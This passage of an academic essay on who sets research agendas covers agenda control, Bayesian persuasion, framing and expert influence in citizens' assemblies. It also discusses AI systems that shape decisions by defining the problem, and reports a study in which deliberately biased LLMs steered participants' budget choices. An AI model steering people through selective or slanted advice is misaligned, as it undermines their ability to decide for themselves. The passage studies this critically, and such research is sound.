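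Modellers have a good answer to part of this. Their scenarios show what meeting a target would require, without recommending it. Governments chose the target, and they also delayed cutting emissions. Once the world has emitted more carbon dioxide than a temperature limit allows, it has to remove some to get back below the limit, whatever modellers prefer. The 2014 assessment warned that removal technologies carried risks and that their availability and scale were uncertain.

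Modellers also added to the list. In 2018 Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues tested pathways with changes in lifestyle, faster electrification and deeper cuts in other greenhouse gases. These greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, the need to remove carbon dioxide. That same year, Arnulf Grubler and colleagues published a scenario that kept warming to 1.5°C without BECCS by assuming much lower energy demand.

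The modellers' defence works best against the charge that they invented the need for negative emissions. It explains less well why BECCS dominated the earlier scenarios, since the later work got noticeably different results from different assumptions. Governments went on to build very little BECCS, so the models' influence on them was limited. The scenarios mainly affected which targets people thought were achievable, and they may have made it easier to put off emissions cuts by suggesting that someone could remove the carbon later.

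### When an AI system defines the problem

Climate modellers chose their models' targets and technologies, and other researchers could dispute those choices. An AI system might make similar choices while answering an ordinary request. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems in schools, workplaces, hospitals and welfare agencies often begin to exercise authority before anyone makes a final decision, because they help define what the decision is about. A system may replace a person's need with a predicted cost, or their merit with a score, and staff then choose among people it has already described in those terms.

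Suppose a research funder asks a system which diseases deserve more study, and the system measures need by the number of diagnosed patients. A disease that doctors often miss would look unimportant. The funder's panel could reject every project the system recommended and still use the system's measure of need.

Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. A person opts when they knowingly make a life-changing decision that they cannot easily reverse. They drift when they enter a new life through inertia or circumstance. Ji worries that AI can let people drift while they appear to be choosing, even when they have plenty of options, because the system has already determined which futures look realistic or responsible.

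Ji also thinks that a probability can make the future look more settled than it is. Some experiences change what people value, so nobody can fully judge them beforehand. Ji makes this point about individual lives, but it may also apply to some research. A discovery about animal minds, for example, could change how much weight people give to animal suffering. Kitcher's deliberators have to set their weights before the research begins, and even with a perfect forecast of the discovery, they would not know which weights they would have afterwards.

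Much of this applies to human advisers too. Grant committees also use crude measures of need and promise, and a written instruction to an AI system may be easier to inspect and change than a committee's habits. Ji's argument is conceptual, so it does not establish how often AI systems narrow people's choices in practice. AI could still make the problem larger. If many funders relied on one system, a disease it overlooked might lose support from all of them at once, whereas separate committees would probably overlook different diseases.

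### Who pays the informant

An informant also needs an income, and its source can affect the list. In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, Jamieson said that readers could not fully understand Kitcher's ideal without knowing how it would work with private sponsorship, patents and multinational corporations.

Kitcher worries that funders will manipulate the public's wishes, but a company can influence deliberators without manipulating anyone. It will pay for research on products it can sell, such as a patented seed, and has little reason to study seed that farmers save for themselves or ways of removing lead from old apartments. After some years, the commercial options have more evidence behind them and better prospects, as the female pill did. Even an honest tutor who summarises the evidence will then pass on the sponsors' priorities. Kitcher's ban on interested experts does not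 solve this problem, because the tutor may have no connection with the sponsors.

The companies that build AI informants may have interests of their own. A company that also invested in drug development, for instance, would benefit if its system presented disease mainly as a problem for new drugs to solve. The company could notice this tendency and leave it alone, without ever having instructed the system to behave that way, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that decision from an oversight.

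Defenders of commercial research can point out that businesses make money by finding needs that others have missed. Kitcher accepts that funders are often happy to pay for information about the people they hope to sell to. Competition could also help with AI, because a customer who distrusts one company's system can consult another's. These incentives work well for people who can pay, but they are much weaker for poor patients or a small group whose problem would be expensive to solve, the people for whom Kitcher most wanted to change the research agenda. Public funding could pay for some of the missing studies, though publicly funded scientists also have careers and favourite projects to advance.

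## How selection and framing can change a choice without a false statement

An informant who wants a particular decision for the sake of a career or a sponsor takes a risk by lying, because other experts may notice. But an informant can also change a decision while telling the truth, and economists, political scientists and psychologists have studied several ways of doing so. Much of their work consists of mathematical models, which show what could happen under stated assumptions but not how often it does.

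### Three projects and one budget

Suppose deliberators can fund one of three equally expensive projects. Project A would be worth 100 to them if it succeeded, and has a 0.2 chance of success. Project B would be worth 30, with a 0.6 chance, and project C would be worth 60, with a 0.4 chance. The expected utilities are 20, 18 and 24, so the deliberators should choose C.

If the informant never mentions C, the deliberators will choose A. Everything they have heard is true and they have reasoned correctly, but they have lost 4 points of expected utility and have no sign that anything is missing. The result is the same whether the informant hid C or had never heard of it.

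An informant who favours B has to do more than leave out C, because A still beats B when C is absent. Suppose the evidence about A is thin, and a careful expert could defend any chance of success between 0.1 and 0.3. If the informant leaves out C and also reports A's chance as 0.15, A's expected utility falls to 15 and the deliberators choose B. An informant who believes the chance is 0.2 would be lying if they called 0.15 their best estimate. But they could choose which projects to count as similar so that the success rate comes out at 15 per cent, and then truthfully report that 15 per cent of similar projects have succeeded.

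The range also helps an informant who favours A. If the informant reports A's chance as 0.25, A has an expected utility of 25 and beats C even on the full list. B cannot win from the full list this way, because C is still worth 24 whatever the informant says about A.

Kitcher's procedure records the whole range, so the deliberators could work out that A overtakes B at a chance of 0.18 and C at 0.24. They would know that A needed a closer look, but would learn nothing about C from that record.

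The harm from an omission depends on how much better the missing project was than the one chosen instead. Omitting C leaves the deliberators 4 points worse off if they choose A and 6 if they choose B, which is a quarter of C's value. Omitting B does no harm, because they would not have chosen it. But a tutor who shortens the list before the deliberators have settled their weights cannot know which omissions will matter.

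Real budgets usually pay for several projects at once, and Kitcher explains why they should. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and have two methods, one likely to work and one that might be quick but might fail completely. If there are enough chemists, they do best to divide themselves between the two methods. If an informant described only the reliable method, they would lose the chance of a quick answer and have no second method if the reliable one failed.

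### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models the shortest possible list, a single proposal. A public agency proposes a budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback that the agency does not control, such as last year's amount or zero.

In a simple example, a research institute will receive 20 if voters reject its proposal. The median voter, whose preferred budget is in the middle of all the voters', wants it to receive 50. Each voter prefers whichever budget is closer to their own ideal. The median voter is indifferent between 20 and 80, since both are 30 away from 50, and everyone who wants more than 50 prefers 80 to 20. If indifferent voters say yes, as Romer and Rosenthal assume, a proposal of 80 passes. A majority would have preferred 50, but the institute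 didn't propose it.

A worse fallback makes the institute more powerful. The institute could get 100 if rejection meant closing it, but only 60 if rejection left it with 40. With a fallback of 50 or more, it could get no increase. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters may approve a new one so expensive that all of them would have preferred something cheaper.

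In the 1970s, the US Congress considered laws that would make it justify each federal programme from zero every few years, in order to eliminate waste. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could increase spending on programmes most legislators thought essential, because an agency could threaten the legislators with losing the programme altogether.

The model applies even if the agency isn't selfish. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a school superintendent who asks for the largest possible budget may sincerely believe that the community needs it. Many scientists who overrate their own fields are presumably sincere too.

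The setter model also assumes that the agency knows what every voter wants, everyone votes, there is only one vote, and the voters do not organise against the proposal. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The most important assumption for research agendas is that only the agency can make a proposal. If any voter could propose 50, that proposal would beat both 80 and 20.

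Kitcher's deliberators are better placed than these voters, because the arbitrator prepares an agenda for every possible level of spending. If they thought 80 was too much, they could choose the agenda for 50. But unless several agendas tie, they see only one at each level, so they have more control over how much to spend than over what to spend it on. A real citizens' panel that had to endorse or reject a single finished plan would have little control over either.

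### The order of the votes

A longer list does not remove this power if somebody controls the voting method. Kitcher proposes majority voting when deliberators cannot agree, but he does not say how they should vote when there are more than two options.

Suppose three deliberators, Anna, Ben and Clara, accept the same chances of success for the three projects but value the results differently. Their average values for the results are 100, 30 and 60, as before. The table shows each person's values multiplied by the chances of success.

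| Deliberator | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 150 × 0.2 = 30 | 35 × 0.6 = 21 | 45 × 0.4 = 18 |
| Ben | 50 × 0.2 = 10 | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | 55 × 0.4 = 22 |
| Clara | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 15 × 0.6 = 9 | 80 × 0.4 = 32 |

Anna and Clara prefer project A to B, Anna and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Clara prefer C to A. Each project therefore loses to one of the others, which political scientists call a majority cycle. If the chair of the meeting puts two projects to a vote and then pits the winner against the third, the project left out of the first vote will win. The chair can get C by starting with A against B, or B by starting with A against C, without hiding a project or distorting a forecast.

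Dropping a project also decides the result here. Without C, A wins; without A, B wins; and without B, C wins. Leaving out B did no harm when the deliberators worked from a single set of weights, but in a cycle it makes C the winner.

Three projects allow only a few outcomes, but a budget can be divided in countless ways. Richard McKelvey studied such choices in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). Each plan can be drawn as a point on a graph, with spending on medicine on one axis and spending on cosmology on the other. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers plans that are closer to it. McKelvey proved that a cycle runs through virtually the whole graph unless some plan can survive a vote against every other, which almost never happens with two or more dimensions.

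Somebody who controls the proposals could therefore lead voters from almost any plan to almost any other through a series of majority votes, even if most voters would have rejected the final plan in a direct vote against the first. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the result to much more varied preferences. The series can end at a plan that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

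The chair has the power this theorem describes only under certain conditions. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists them. The chair must know everyone's preferences and be free to choose the order and number of proposals. Voters must support a new plan even when they find it only slightly better than the old one, and they must treat each vote as if it were the last. Under ordinary parliamentary rules, the status quo enters the voting last, so the final plan has to beat it directly. That removes most of the power McKelvey described and leaves the chair in the position of Romer and Rosenthal's agency, picking their favourite among the plans that can beat the status quo.

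Feld and colleagues also found that moving voters away from the centre is much harder than moving them towards it. The centre is the smallest circle that meets every line with no more than half the voters' favourite points on either side. If the circle is small, getting to an extreme plan may take a very long series of proposals that make large jumps across the map. A panel would probably become suspicious well before the end.

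Voters who think ahead can still be manipulated this way, though they are safer if the chair has to publish the whole agenda before voting starts. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which the chair makes one proposal at a time and adapts each one to the result of the last vote. The legislators look ahead and the chair cannot commit to future proposals, but she still gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, from any starting point. The result requires a condition on people's preferences, called manipulability, which holds in problems about distributing resources. Setting a research budget is such a problem, so a panel has good reason to insist on an agenda fixed in advance.

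The deliberators might also resolve a cycle through discussion. If Clara persuaded Anna to value C at 55 instead of 45, Anna would rank it above B, by 22 to 21. C would then beat both other projects, so the order of voting would no longer matter. Kitcher's deliberators spend a long time explaining their wishes to one another, so this could happen fairly often.

Political theorists disagree about whether deliberation removes cycles in majority preferences. William Riker argued that cycles make it hard to say what a majority wants, and Gerry Mackie replied that Riker had exaggerated the problem. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case, and finds neither a good theoretical reason nor solid evidence to believe that deliberation removes cycles. He also thinks cycles are less troubling when citizens decide policy for themselves than when democracy gives them a limited role. Kitcher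 hoped that odd voting results would be rare, but on Ingham's view discussion alone gives little reason to expect this.

### Choosing what to test

Even when there is only one project, with no rival to hide and no voting order to arrange, an informant can influence the decision by choosing what evidence to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard model, in which a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full result to a judge. The same numbers apply equally well to research funding.

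Suppose an adviser wants a project funded whether or not it is promising. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that it is. The deliberators will fund it only if they think the chance is at least 50 per cent. The adviser designs a preliminary study, tells the deliberators how it works, and reports the result truthfully. The project would get no money without a study, and a perfect study would get it funded 30 per cent of the time.

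The adviser can do better with a study that makes mistakes in one direction. Let it pass every promising project, and also pass a fraction *q* of the unpromising ones. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a project is promising, given that it has passed, is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7*q* is no more than 0.3, so *q* can be as high as 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The project then passes, and the adviser gets the money, with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

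Out of 100 such projects, 30 are promising and 70 are not. The study passes all 30 promising projects and 30 of the others. The deliberators know that only half of the projects that pass are promising, but a 50 per cent chance is just enough for them, so they fund all 60.

No truthful study could get the project funded more than 60 per cent of the time. A study can raise or lower the deliberators' belief that the project is promising, but across all its possible results that belief must average the 30 per cent they started with. If they funded the project more than 60 per cent of the time, and believed it at least 50 per cent likely to be promising each time, the average would exceed 30 per cent.

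These deliberators reason perfectly and know exactly what the adviser wants, yet the whole benefit of the study goes to the adviser. If funding a dud and rejecting a promising project are equally bad, rejecting all 100 projects would have given the deliberators 70 correct decisions. With the study, they are right about the 40 projects they reject and about 30 of the 60 they fund, which is again 70. A perfect study would have made all 100 decisions correct.

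The model assumes that the adviser cannot tamper with the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic when a study's design is public and outsiders can verify its findings. One of their examples is the rule that major medical journals will consider a clinical trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Registration stops people from burying or altering results, but it doesn't stop them from choosing a convenient study to run.

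The adviser's gain also depends on the decision being all-or-nothing. If deliberators funded each project in proportion to its chance of being promising, every truthful study would bring in the same amount on average, because such studies don't change their belief on average. An adviser who wanted only a larger budget would then have no reason to prefer a flawed study to a perfect one. Funders who can start with small grants and increase them are therefore harder to exploit in this way than funders who have to say yes or no.

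The adviser must also know what the deliberators believe at the start. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption and considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, the true share of guilty defendants could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent. If the adviser had assumed a starting belief of 30 per cent but the deliberators had actually started at 20, a pass from the study would have raised their belief only to about 37 per cent, and they would have funded nothing. An adviser who is unsure what the deliberators believe therefore has a reason to commission a more accurate study.

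Kamenica and Gentzkow model a lobby group trying to influence a politician who can choose any policy along a scale. They find that the group should usually commission either a completely revealing study or none. Yet studies paid for by an industry often seem to favour it. To explain this, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that the sponsors may be able to distort the results afterwards, or that the sponsors' aims differ from those in the model.

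### The same numbers in different words

People who are not fully rational may respond to the wording of a choice as well as its content. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 people who read this version, 72 per cent chose the certain programme.

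Other participants read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain programme this time, although 400 deaths out of 600 is the same outcome as 200 lives saved. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses.

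Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals in choices about money, some of them hypothetical and some with real stakes.

The two versions may not mean the same thing to every reader. Some could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain programme look better than it does in the other version. Those readers could choose differently in the two versions without being inconsistent, but an informant could still sway deliberators by leaving the sentence ambiguous.

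A tutor could describe project C as having a 40 per cent chance of success or a 60 per cent chance of failure, and the two descriptions might get different reactions. Most framing of research also changes which facts are presented. For example, supporters of the Human Genome Project could talk about curing disease or about how organisms develop. The disease experiment shows that wording can matter even when the facts stay fixed, but its 50-point gap doesn't estimate how far a tutor could move a group of deliberators.

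Discussion might weaken the framing effect if some deliberators had read about lives saved and others about deaths, because they could compare versions and realise that the programmes were the same. Discussion would probably help less if everyone had read the same version, and their agreement might make them more confident in a choice that depended on the wording.

This gives Kitcher some hope, because his deliberators talk to one another at length. But they may all have learned about a project from the same tutors, and then nobody would bring a rival description to the discussion. They would benefit most from a second description by someone other than those tutors.

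### Motives, new options and second opinions

Some of these results hold only if the informant has a goal. Little's (2023) overview of formal models defines persuasion as an attempt to make someone's beliefs or behaviour more favourable to the persuader. An adviser who wanted only for the deliberators to decide correctly would commission the perfect study, and an institute that wanted what the median voter wanted would ask for 50. A system without goals, like the one Bengio and colleagues hope to build, would have no reason to do otherwise.

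Someone can leave out C without having a goal, through ignorance or lack of space. Framing doesn't require a goal either, because anyone who describes a risky project has to choose some words. When majority preferences form a cycle, steering the group towards a particular plan takes a goal and a good deal of knowledge. But even if a chair with no preference drew the order of the votes out of a hat, that order would still determine whether Anna, Ben and Clara funded A, B or C.

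Deliberators can protect themselves from a take-it-or-leave-it offer if they can add options, because somebody will have a reason to propose 50. Being able to add options repairs the omission of C only if one of them has heard of C. It can also create a cycle. When Anna, Ben and Clara can choose only between A and B, A wins and a chair has nothing to manipulate, but once somebody adds C, they have a cycle. Romer and Rosenthal mention that controlled agendas have the advantage of always producing a decision, although in this example the decision would be to fund A, the project worth 4 points less on average.

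Adding projects to the list does not correct a slanted study. For that, the deliberators need evidence of their own, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little would help the judge. Suppose the deliberators can check any project that passes the study, using a method that is right four times in five. A good result raises the chance that the project is promising from 50 to 80 per cent, and a bad one lowers it to 20. They then fund only half the projects that pass, and the adviser's success rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent. If the deliberators could run the check whatever the study found, an adviser who expected this could redesign the study, but even the best design for the adviser would get the money only about 43 per cent of the time.

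Other people's opinions can also replace evidence that deliberators have no time to gather. Lupia (1992) modelled referendums in which voters know less about a new proposal than about the status quo and are unsure what its sponsor wants, but can see who endorses it. A voter who knows little about research budgets may learn a lot from hearing that a patients' group supports a plan and a taxpayers' group opposes it, especially if the groups have something to lose by misleading people. Consulting rival informants could expose a selective forecast in the same way. But an endorsement is advice about an existing proposal, so a voter who learns that 80 is far too much for the institute still has to choose between 80 and 20.

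## Whether people follow those who inform them

Most research on expert influence comes from mini-publics, in which a cross-section of citizens hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Researchers have measured what panels talk about, which proposals reach their final reports and how members' opinions change. Talk is the easiest of these to measure but the weakest evidence that informants decide anything, because a panel could spend an afternoon on a question an expert raised and then vote against what the expert wanted. A panel could also adopt an expert's proposal because its members had good reasons of their own.

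### What the Irish Citizens' Assembly talked about

Between 2016 and 2018, 99 Irish citizens met at weekends to discuss abortion, ageing, climate change, referendums and fixed-term parliaments. On a typical day, experts gave talks, the members discussed the talks privately at round tables, and each table wrote questions for a public session with the experts. In *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, Müller, Kennedy and Maher (2023) used recordings of the public sessions to test whether the experts' topics carried over into the questions and answers.

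They transcribed more than 380,000 words from 64 expert talks, 24 question sessions and 19 other items, such as opening addresses. They left out fixed-term parliaments because there was too little material. For each of the other issues, a statistical model grouped words that tended to occur together into seven to ten topics, such as pensions or housing in the debate on ageing. It then estimated how much of each session went to each topic.

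When an expert spoke almost entirely about one topic, that topic could be expected to fill about half of a later question session, with a margin of error from 40 to 70 per cent. Opening addresses and voting procedures had no such effect. The result held when Müller and colleagues removed any one of the four issues, and grew stronger when they removed purely procedural topics.

The experts therefore shaped the discussion without taking it over. But the figures may overstate how far citizens took up the experts' topics, because the question sessions include the experts' answers. Müller and colleagues checked four sessions and found that 63 of the 69 answers directly addressed the question, which they take as a sign that the sessions reflect what members had discussed in private. But the transcripts therefore also contain a good deal of experts talking about their own subjects. And people who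 have just heard a pensions expert will naturally ask about pensions, whether or not they agree with the expert.

The speaker's identity also seemed to matter. Müller and colleagues took each expert's main topic and subtracted its share of the talk from its share of the later question session. If an expert spent 80 per cent of a talk on housing and the session spent 50 per cent on it, the score would be minus 30 points. Women scored about 22 points lower than men on average, after allowing for the issue and the speaker's profession. Women gave only 23 of the 64 talks, and they may have spoken on different topics from men. Still, if members responded only to the content of a talk, the speaker's sex should make no difference. Academics also scored lower than other speakers, but that difference mostly disappeared in a second analysis.

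### From a speaker's proposal to the ballot

Müller and colleagues did not measure how anyone voted. The assembly's work on climate change offers a better test of whether experts affected the outcome, because researchers can compare the 13 recommendations it produced with the speakers' proposals. For *Climate change communication and public engagement in interpersonal deliberative settings*, Muradova, Walker and Colli (2020) watched all 21 climate presentations, listed each speaker's proposals and scored how closely each proposal matched an item on the final ballot paper. They also scored the speakers on six principles of good communication, such as speaking confidently, using real-life examples and telling a human story.

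Because there were only 21 speakers, the researchers looked for combinations of features that successful speakers shared. Experts got a high proportion of their proposals onto the ballot if they communicated well and either made many proposals or had their points repeated by other speakers. Communicating well was not enough by itself. One expert made seven proposals, five of which reached the ballot.

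Speakers invited to describe their own experience had more influence when their message was short and distinctive. One spoke only about food waste, which nobody else had mentioned, and the assembly took up two of the speaker's four proposals. If the organisers had given that place to someone else, the assembly would probably have made no recommendation about food waste.

The effect of repetition is harder to interpret. Muradova and colleagues suggest that hearing a proposal several times may make it easier to remember or more credible, but they note that speakers may have repeated ideas already prominent in Irish debates. Members could reasonably treat agreement among experts as evidence if the experts had reached their views independently, but it would be weaker evidence if they had picked up the idea from one another. A speaker's confidence and storytelling are even poorer guides, since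 they have little to do with whether a policy would work.

*Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy*, which uses interviews and documents as well as recordings, gives the experts an even larger role. The speakers put forward about 60 policy options, and all the assembly's recommendations reflected something they had proposed. Members were free to add ideas, and one suggested encouraging seaweed production as an alternative to animal protein, but they mostly asked the experts to explain things. One member recalled asking them to "tell us what to advise". A separate group of expert advisers helped to draft the ballot, and one of them said the group had raised most of the recommendations.

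Members helped narrow 60 options to 13 recommendations by commenting on drafts, but they shared that task with the advisers and the civil servants who ran the assembly. Only the members voted on the final recommendations, each of which won at least 80 per cent support. The prime minister rejected one of them, a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming, as soon as the report came out, so the government had not simply used the assembly to get the answer it wanted.

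The large majorities do not show whether the experts convinced the members or the members deferred to them. Support was higher on climate change than on any of the assembly's other topics. One possible reason is that members arrived with firmer views on abortion than on farm emissions, and so had less need to be told what to recommend on abortion.

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer came closer to measuring a change of mind when they studied an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental question. They measured the jurors' preferences at the start, after the information phase, and after deliberation. Muradova and colleagues report that the significant change appeared in the second measurement. Kitcher would expect tutoring to have this effect. But a misleading briefing could have produced the same pattern, and nobody gave a second jury a different briefing for comparison.

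### Who becomes a witness

If information changes opinions more than discussion does, the choice of informants is very important. In practice, that choice can depend on who is available on the day. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020) studied three citizens' juries on wind farms in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*. The juries met in Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014 and had 47 jurors in total. Each jury met on two Saturdays. On the first, it heard from two witnesses who supported wind farms, two who opposed them, and one whom the organisers described as neutral.

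A supervising board chose the candidates. The organisers had to approach 25 people to find seven witnesses, and one of the seven was a board member, because they could find nobody else. All seven were men, although the organisers had invited several women. The board decided not to invite people who could describe living near a wind farm, and at least half of the witnesses later said such testimony would have improved the sessions.

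The organisers asked the neutral witness to explain the wider context and cover the range of relevant issues, "rather as a teacher might". This gave him more opportunity than anyone else to define what the jurors were deciding. The jurors found his talk helpful, but they and some other witnesses questioned whether he was neutral. Unlike the advocates, he had no opponent who could correct him. An organiser who worries mainly about bias in the advocates may therefore leave the most influential talk unopposed.

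Roberts and colleagues interviewed all seven witnesses. At least three thought their job was to educate the jurors, and four doubted the jurors could learn much in the time available. The witnesses generally considered their own evidence sound and their opponents' evidence poor. Some wanted the organisers to check everyone's claims beforehand, although none of the seven had sent in their slides in advance when asked.

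The jurors questioned the evidence closely and tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed. Several witnesses said they had not been prepared for such a demanding experience. This is good evidence that ordinary people don't simply absorb what experts tell them. It is weaker evidence about what happens when experts leave something out, because the jurors could only cross-examine the witnesses who appeared, and only about the claims they had made.

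Citizens can find other people to inform them when organisers allow it. Roberts and colleagues compared the Scottish juries with nine other mini-publics on energy and the environment. In one of these, a South Australian jury on the nuclear industry, a stakeholder group suggested 160 possible witnesses and the jurors added 40. A public inquiry had helped those jurors by already setting out the main issues.

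### What two Oregon panels were willing to believe

In Oregon, panels of 24 citizens have studied proposed laws before the public votes on them. Each panel hears from advocates and experts for five days, then writes a one-page statement, which the state includes in the guide it sends to every registered voter's household. Rountree (2021), in *Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation*, studied recordings and transcripts of two panels from 2012. One considered a measure to allow private casinos, and the other considered whether the state should spend surplus tax revenue on schools instead of returning it to companies.

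Both panels began by listing qualities of reliable information, including relevance, neutrality and clarity. As the days went on, they relied more on whether they could verify a claim, which usually meant that somebody could point to a document or a countable fact. The panel on school funding asked whether the law would guarantee the money for schools and, after an email from a lawyer for the state legislature, concluded that it would not.

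Panelists gave less weight to witnesses' bias than Rountree expected. The same panel considered inviting a witness from an education association whom its members described as very biased. They decided her bias didn't rule her out, because she understood school budgets and they knew which side she was on. When a former police chief warned the casino panel about crime, members noticed that she opposed the measure but objected mainly that she hadn't supported her claims.

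The panels had much more trouble with forecasts. Each side of the casino dispute brought an economist, and the two predicted different effects on state revenue and on casinos run by Native American tribes. One frustrated panellist asked which numbers were reliable, and another replied that they were scientific guesses. The panel eventually told voters that economists disagreed. It also changed "would" to "could" in a sentence saying that private casinos would reduce the tribes' gaming revenue.

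The panel was cautious even about simple arithmetic. It reported that the state lottery received about 65 cents of every dollar of revenue from its own machines and would receive 25 cents from private casinos. One member suggested adding that the casinos would need about $2.50 in revenue to make up the lottery's share of each dollar lost from the machines. The panel left this out because the calculation was based on the assumption that one kind of gambling would replace the other.

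A panel like this would be hard to impress with an inflated promise about research. But Kitcher's deliberators also need to act on good forecasts, and the Oregon panels tended to give up on a forecast once a rival expert contradicted it. Someone who wanted to stop a line of research might only need to find one expert who would say its prospects were poor. Insisting on verifiable claims would probably also favour research with early, measurable results over work whose value is hard to estimate.

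Rountree interprets two panels, both of which dealt with economic questions and heard from organised opponents, and does not measure how often panels in general reject forecasts. Some of the uncertainty may have been justified, since the effects of a new casino are hard to predict. Rountree suggests that panels could sometimes settle a dispute by deciding who has to prove what. One panellist tried this by pointing out that nobody had produced research showing that more casinos cause more problem gambling, but he failed to persuade the others.

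### Ten options for Dutch climate policy

*Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy* compares the Irish assembly, which could recommend any climate policy, with a Dutch exercise in which citizens chose from a list that others had prepared. The Dutch method, Participatory Value Evaluation, puts people in the position of a policymaker with a target to meet and a limited set of measures. In this case, 10,810 people used a website to advise on how the Netherlands could cut its emissions by 55 per cent from the 1990 level by 2030.

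The website offered ten options, including a meat tax, offshore wind farms and subsidies for electric cars. Participants moved a slider for each option, from no extra effort to strong extra effort, and could see how close their choices came to the target. They could also click on an option to read about its cost and effects. Afterwards they explained their choices in writing and could propose their own measures.

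Seven of the ten options won majority support, so participants were willing to reject some. They worked alone at a screen, so no speaker could win them over with a good story. But the researchers who designed the exercise had chosen the ten options, in consultation with policymakers and outside experts, and had presented the predicted effects as settled facts. The website said, for example, that road pricing would reduce commuting time, and participants had nobody to question about such predictions.

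In a sample of 2,000 comments, the most common complaint was that the list of options was too short, which 148 people mentioned. Others proposed ideas that were not on the list, such as giving legal rights to nature or reducing child benefits. The researchers put a selection of these ideas in their report but left them out of the main conclusions because they found it hard to decide which ones to include. By then it was also too late for other participants to consider or choose them.

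Lang (2008), in *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums*, illustrates this kind of influence with public meetings on city budgets. If organisers ask citizens to close a deficit only by cutting spending, the citizens can argue about which services to cut but cannot choose to raise taxes. Lang's chapter concerns the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly, which considered how the Canadian province should elect its legislature. She distinguishes omitting options from the nondecisions that Bachrach and Baratz described and from choosing a method for combining people's preferences. In the Dutch case, the researchers also chose the method, since they turned thousands of individual choices into percentages of support.

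The exercise did give citizens some influence over ends. The researchers drew four common principles from the written comments, including that polluters should pay and that the government should protect people on lower incomes. Participants were also reluctant to accept measures that affected them personally unless they could see the government acting against large polluters. According to interviews, Dutch policymakers had not been fully aware of these principles, and the climate minister later promised to consider them. So citizens still told the government something new about what mattered to them, although they had no say over the list and the researchers decided how to condense their comments.

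Two of the people who made the comparison had helped develop the Dutch exercise, one as its coordinator for content. They acknowledge that this could have biased them. It also gave them access to decisions that outsiders would not have seen. Their account is fairly critical of their own method.

### When influence becomes undue

The largest review of such studies, Newig's conference paper *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, covers 92 empirical studies and finds substantial evidence that experts influence both the discussions and the recommendations. Newig argues that whether this influence is undue depends on the assembly's design and political setting. The risk of undue influence is greatest when time is short, the subject is very technical, or the organisers choose experts from a narrow range or without explaining how. When assemblies have more time, competing experts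 and neutral facilitators, participants can reinterpret what they hear and reach independent judgements.

This fits the Irish climate discussions, which lasted only two weekends and covered a technical subject. Other climate assemblies suggest that time alone does not explain the difference. The French assembly met for seven weekends, and *Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy* cites research showing that experts still had a significant effect on the outcome. The British assembly met for six, and its members seem to have said little about the experts' information in their small-group deliberations. Besides giving talks, the British experts joined some of these groups, which may have made it easier to question them.

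Newig's conclusion also depends on what counts as undue influence. Influence cannot be undue merely because experts changed the result, or informing people would always be a fault. *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), a report from CAST, a British research centre on climate change and society, states that no method can simply reflect citizens' underlying wishes. The recommendations always come partly from the experts and organisers.

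A better test is whether the same people would have chosen differently after another, equally accurate briefing. If so, the difference came from the informant's choices, not the facts. Mini-publics are poorly suited to this test because each one is expensive and usually happens only once.

### AI systems as informants

Researchers can run the comparison much more easily with AI systems, because they can give the same system different biases and randomly assign people to a version. Fisher and colleagues (2025) did this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, with 299 American Democrats and Republicans. In one task, participants imagined they were mayors dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a division, discussed it with an AI system that had a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither, and then made a final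 decision.

People tended to move their money in the direction of the system's bias, even when it went against their own party. Those who said they knew more about AI seemed to be affected somewhat less. Dividing a budget is much closer to Kitcher's problem than giving an opinion on a political issue, and because assignment was random, the system's bias very probably caused the difference. But the money was imaginary, the conversations were short, and participants could not consult a second adviser or one another. The researchers had also fixed the four areas of spending, so the experiment tested the effect of slanted advice about a list, not of changing the list.

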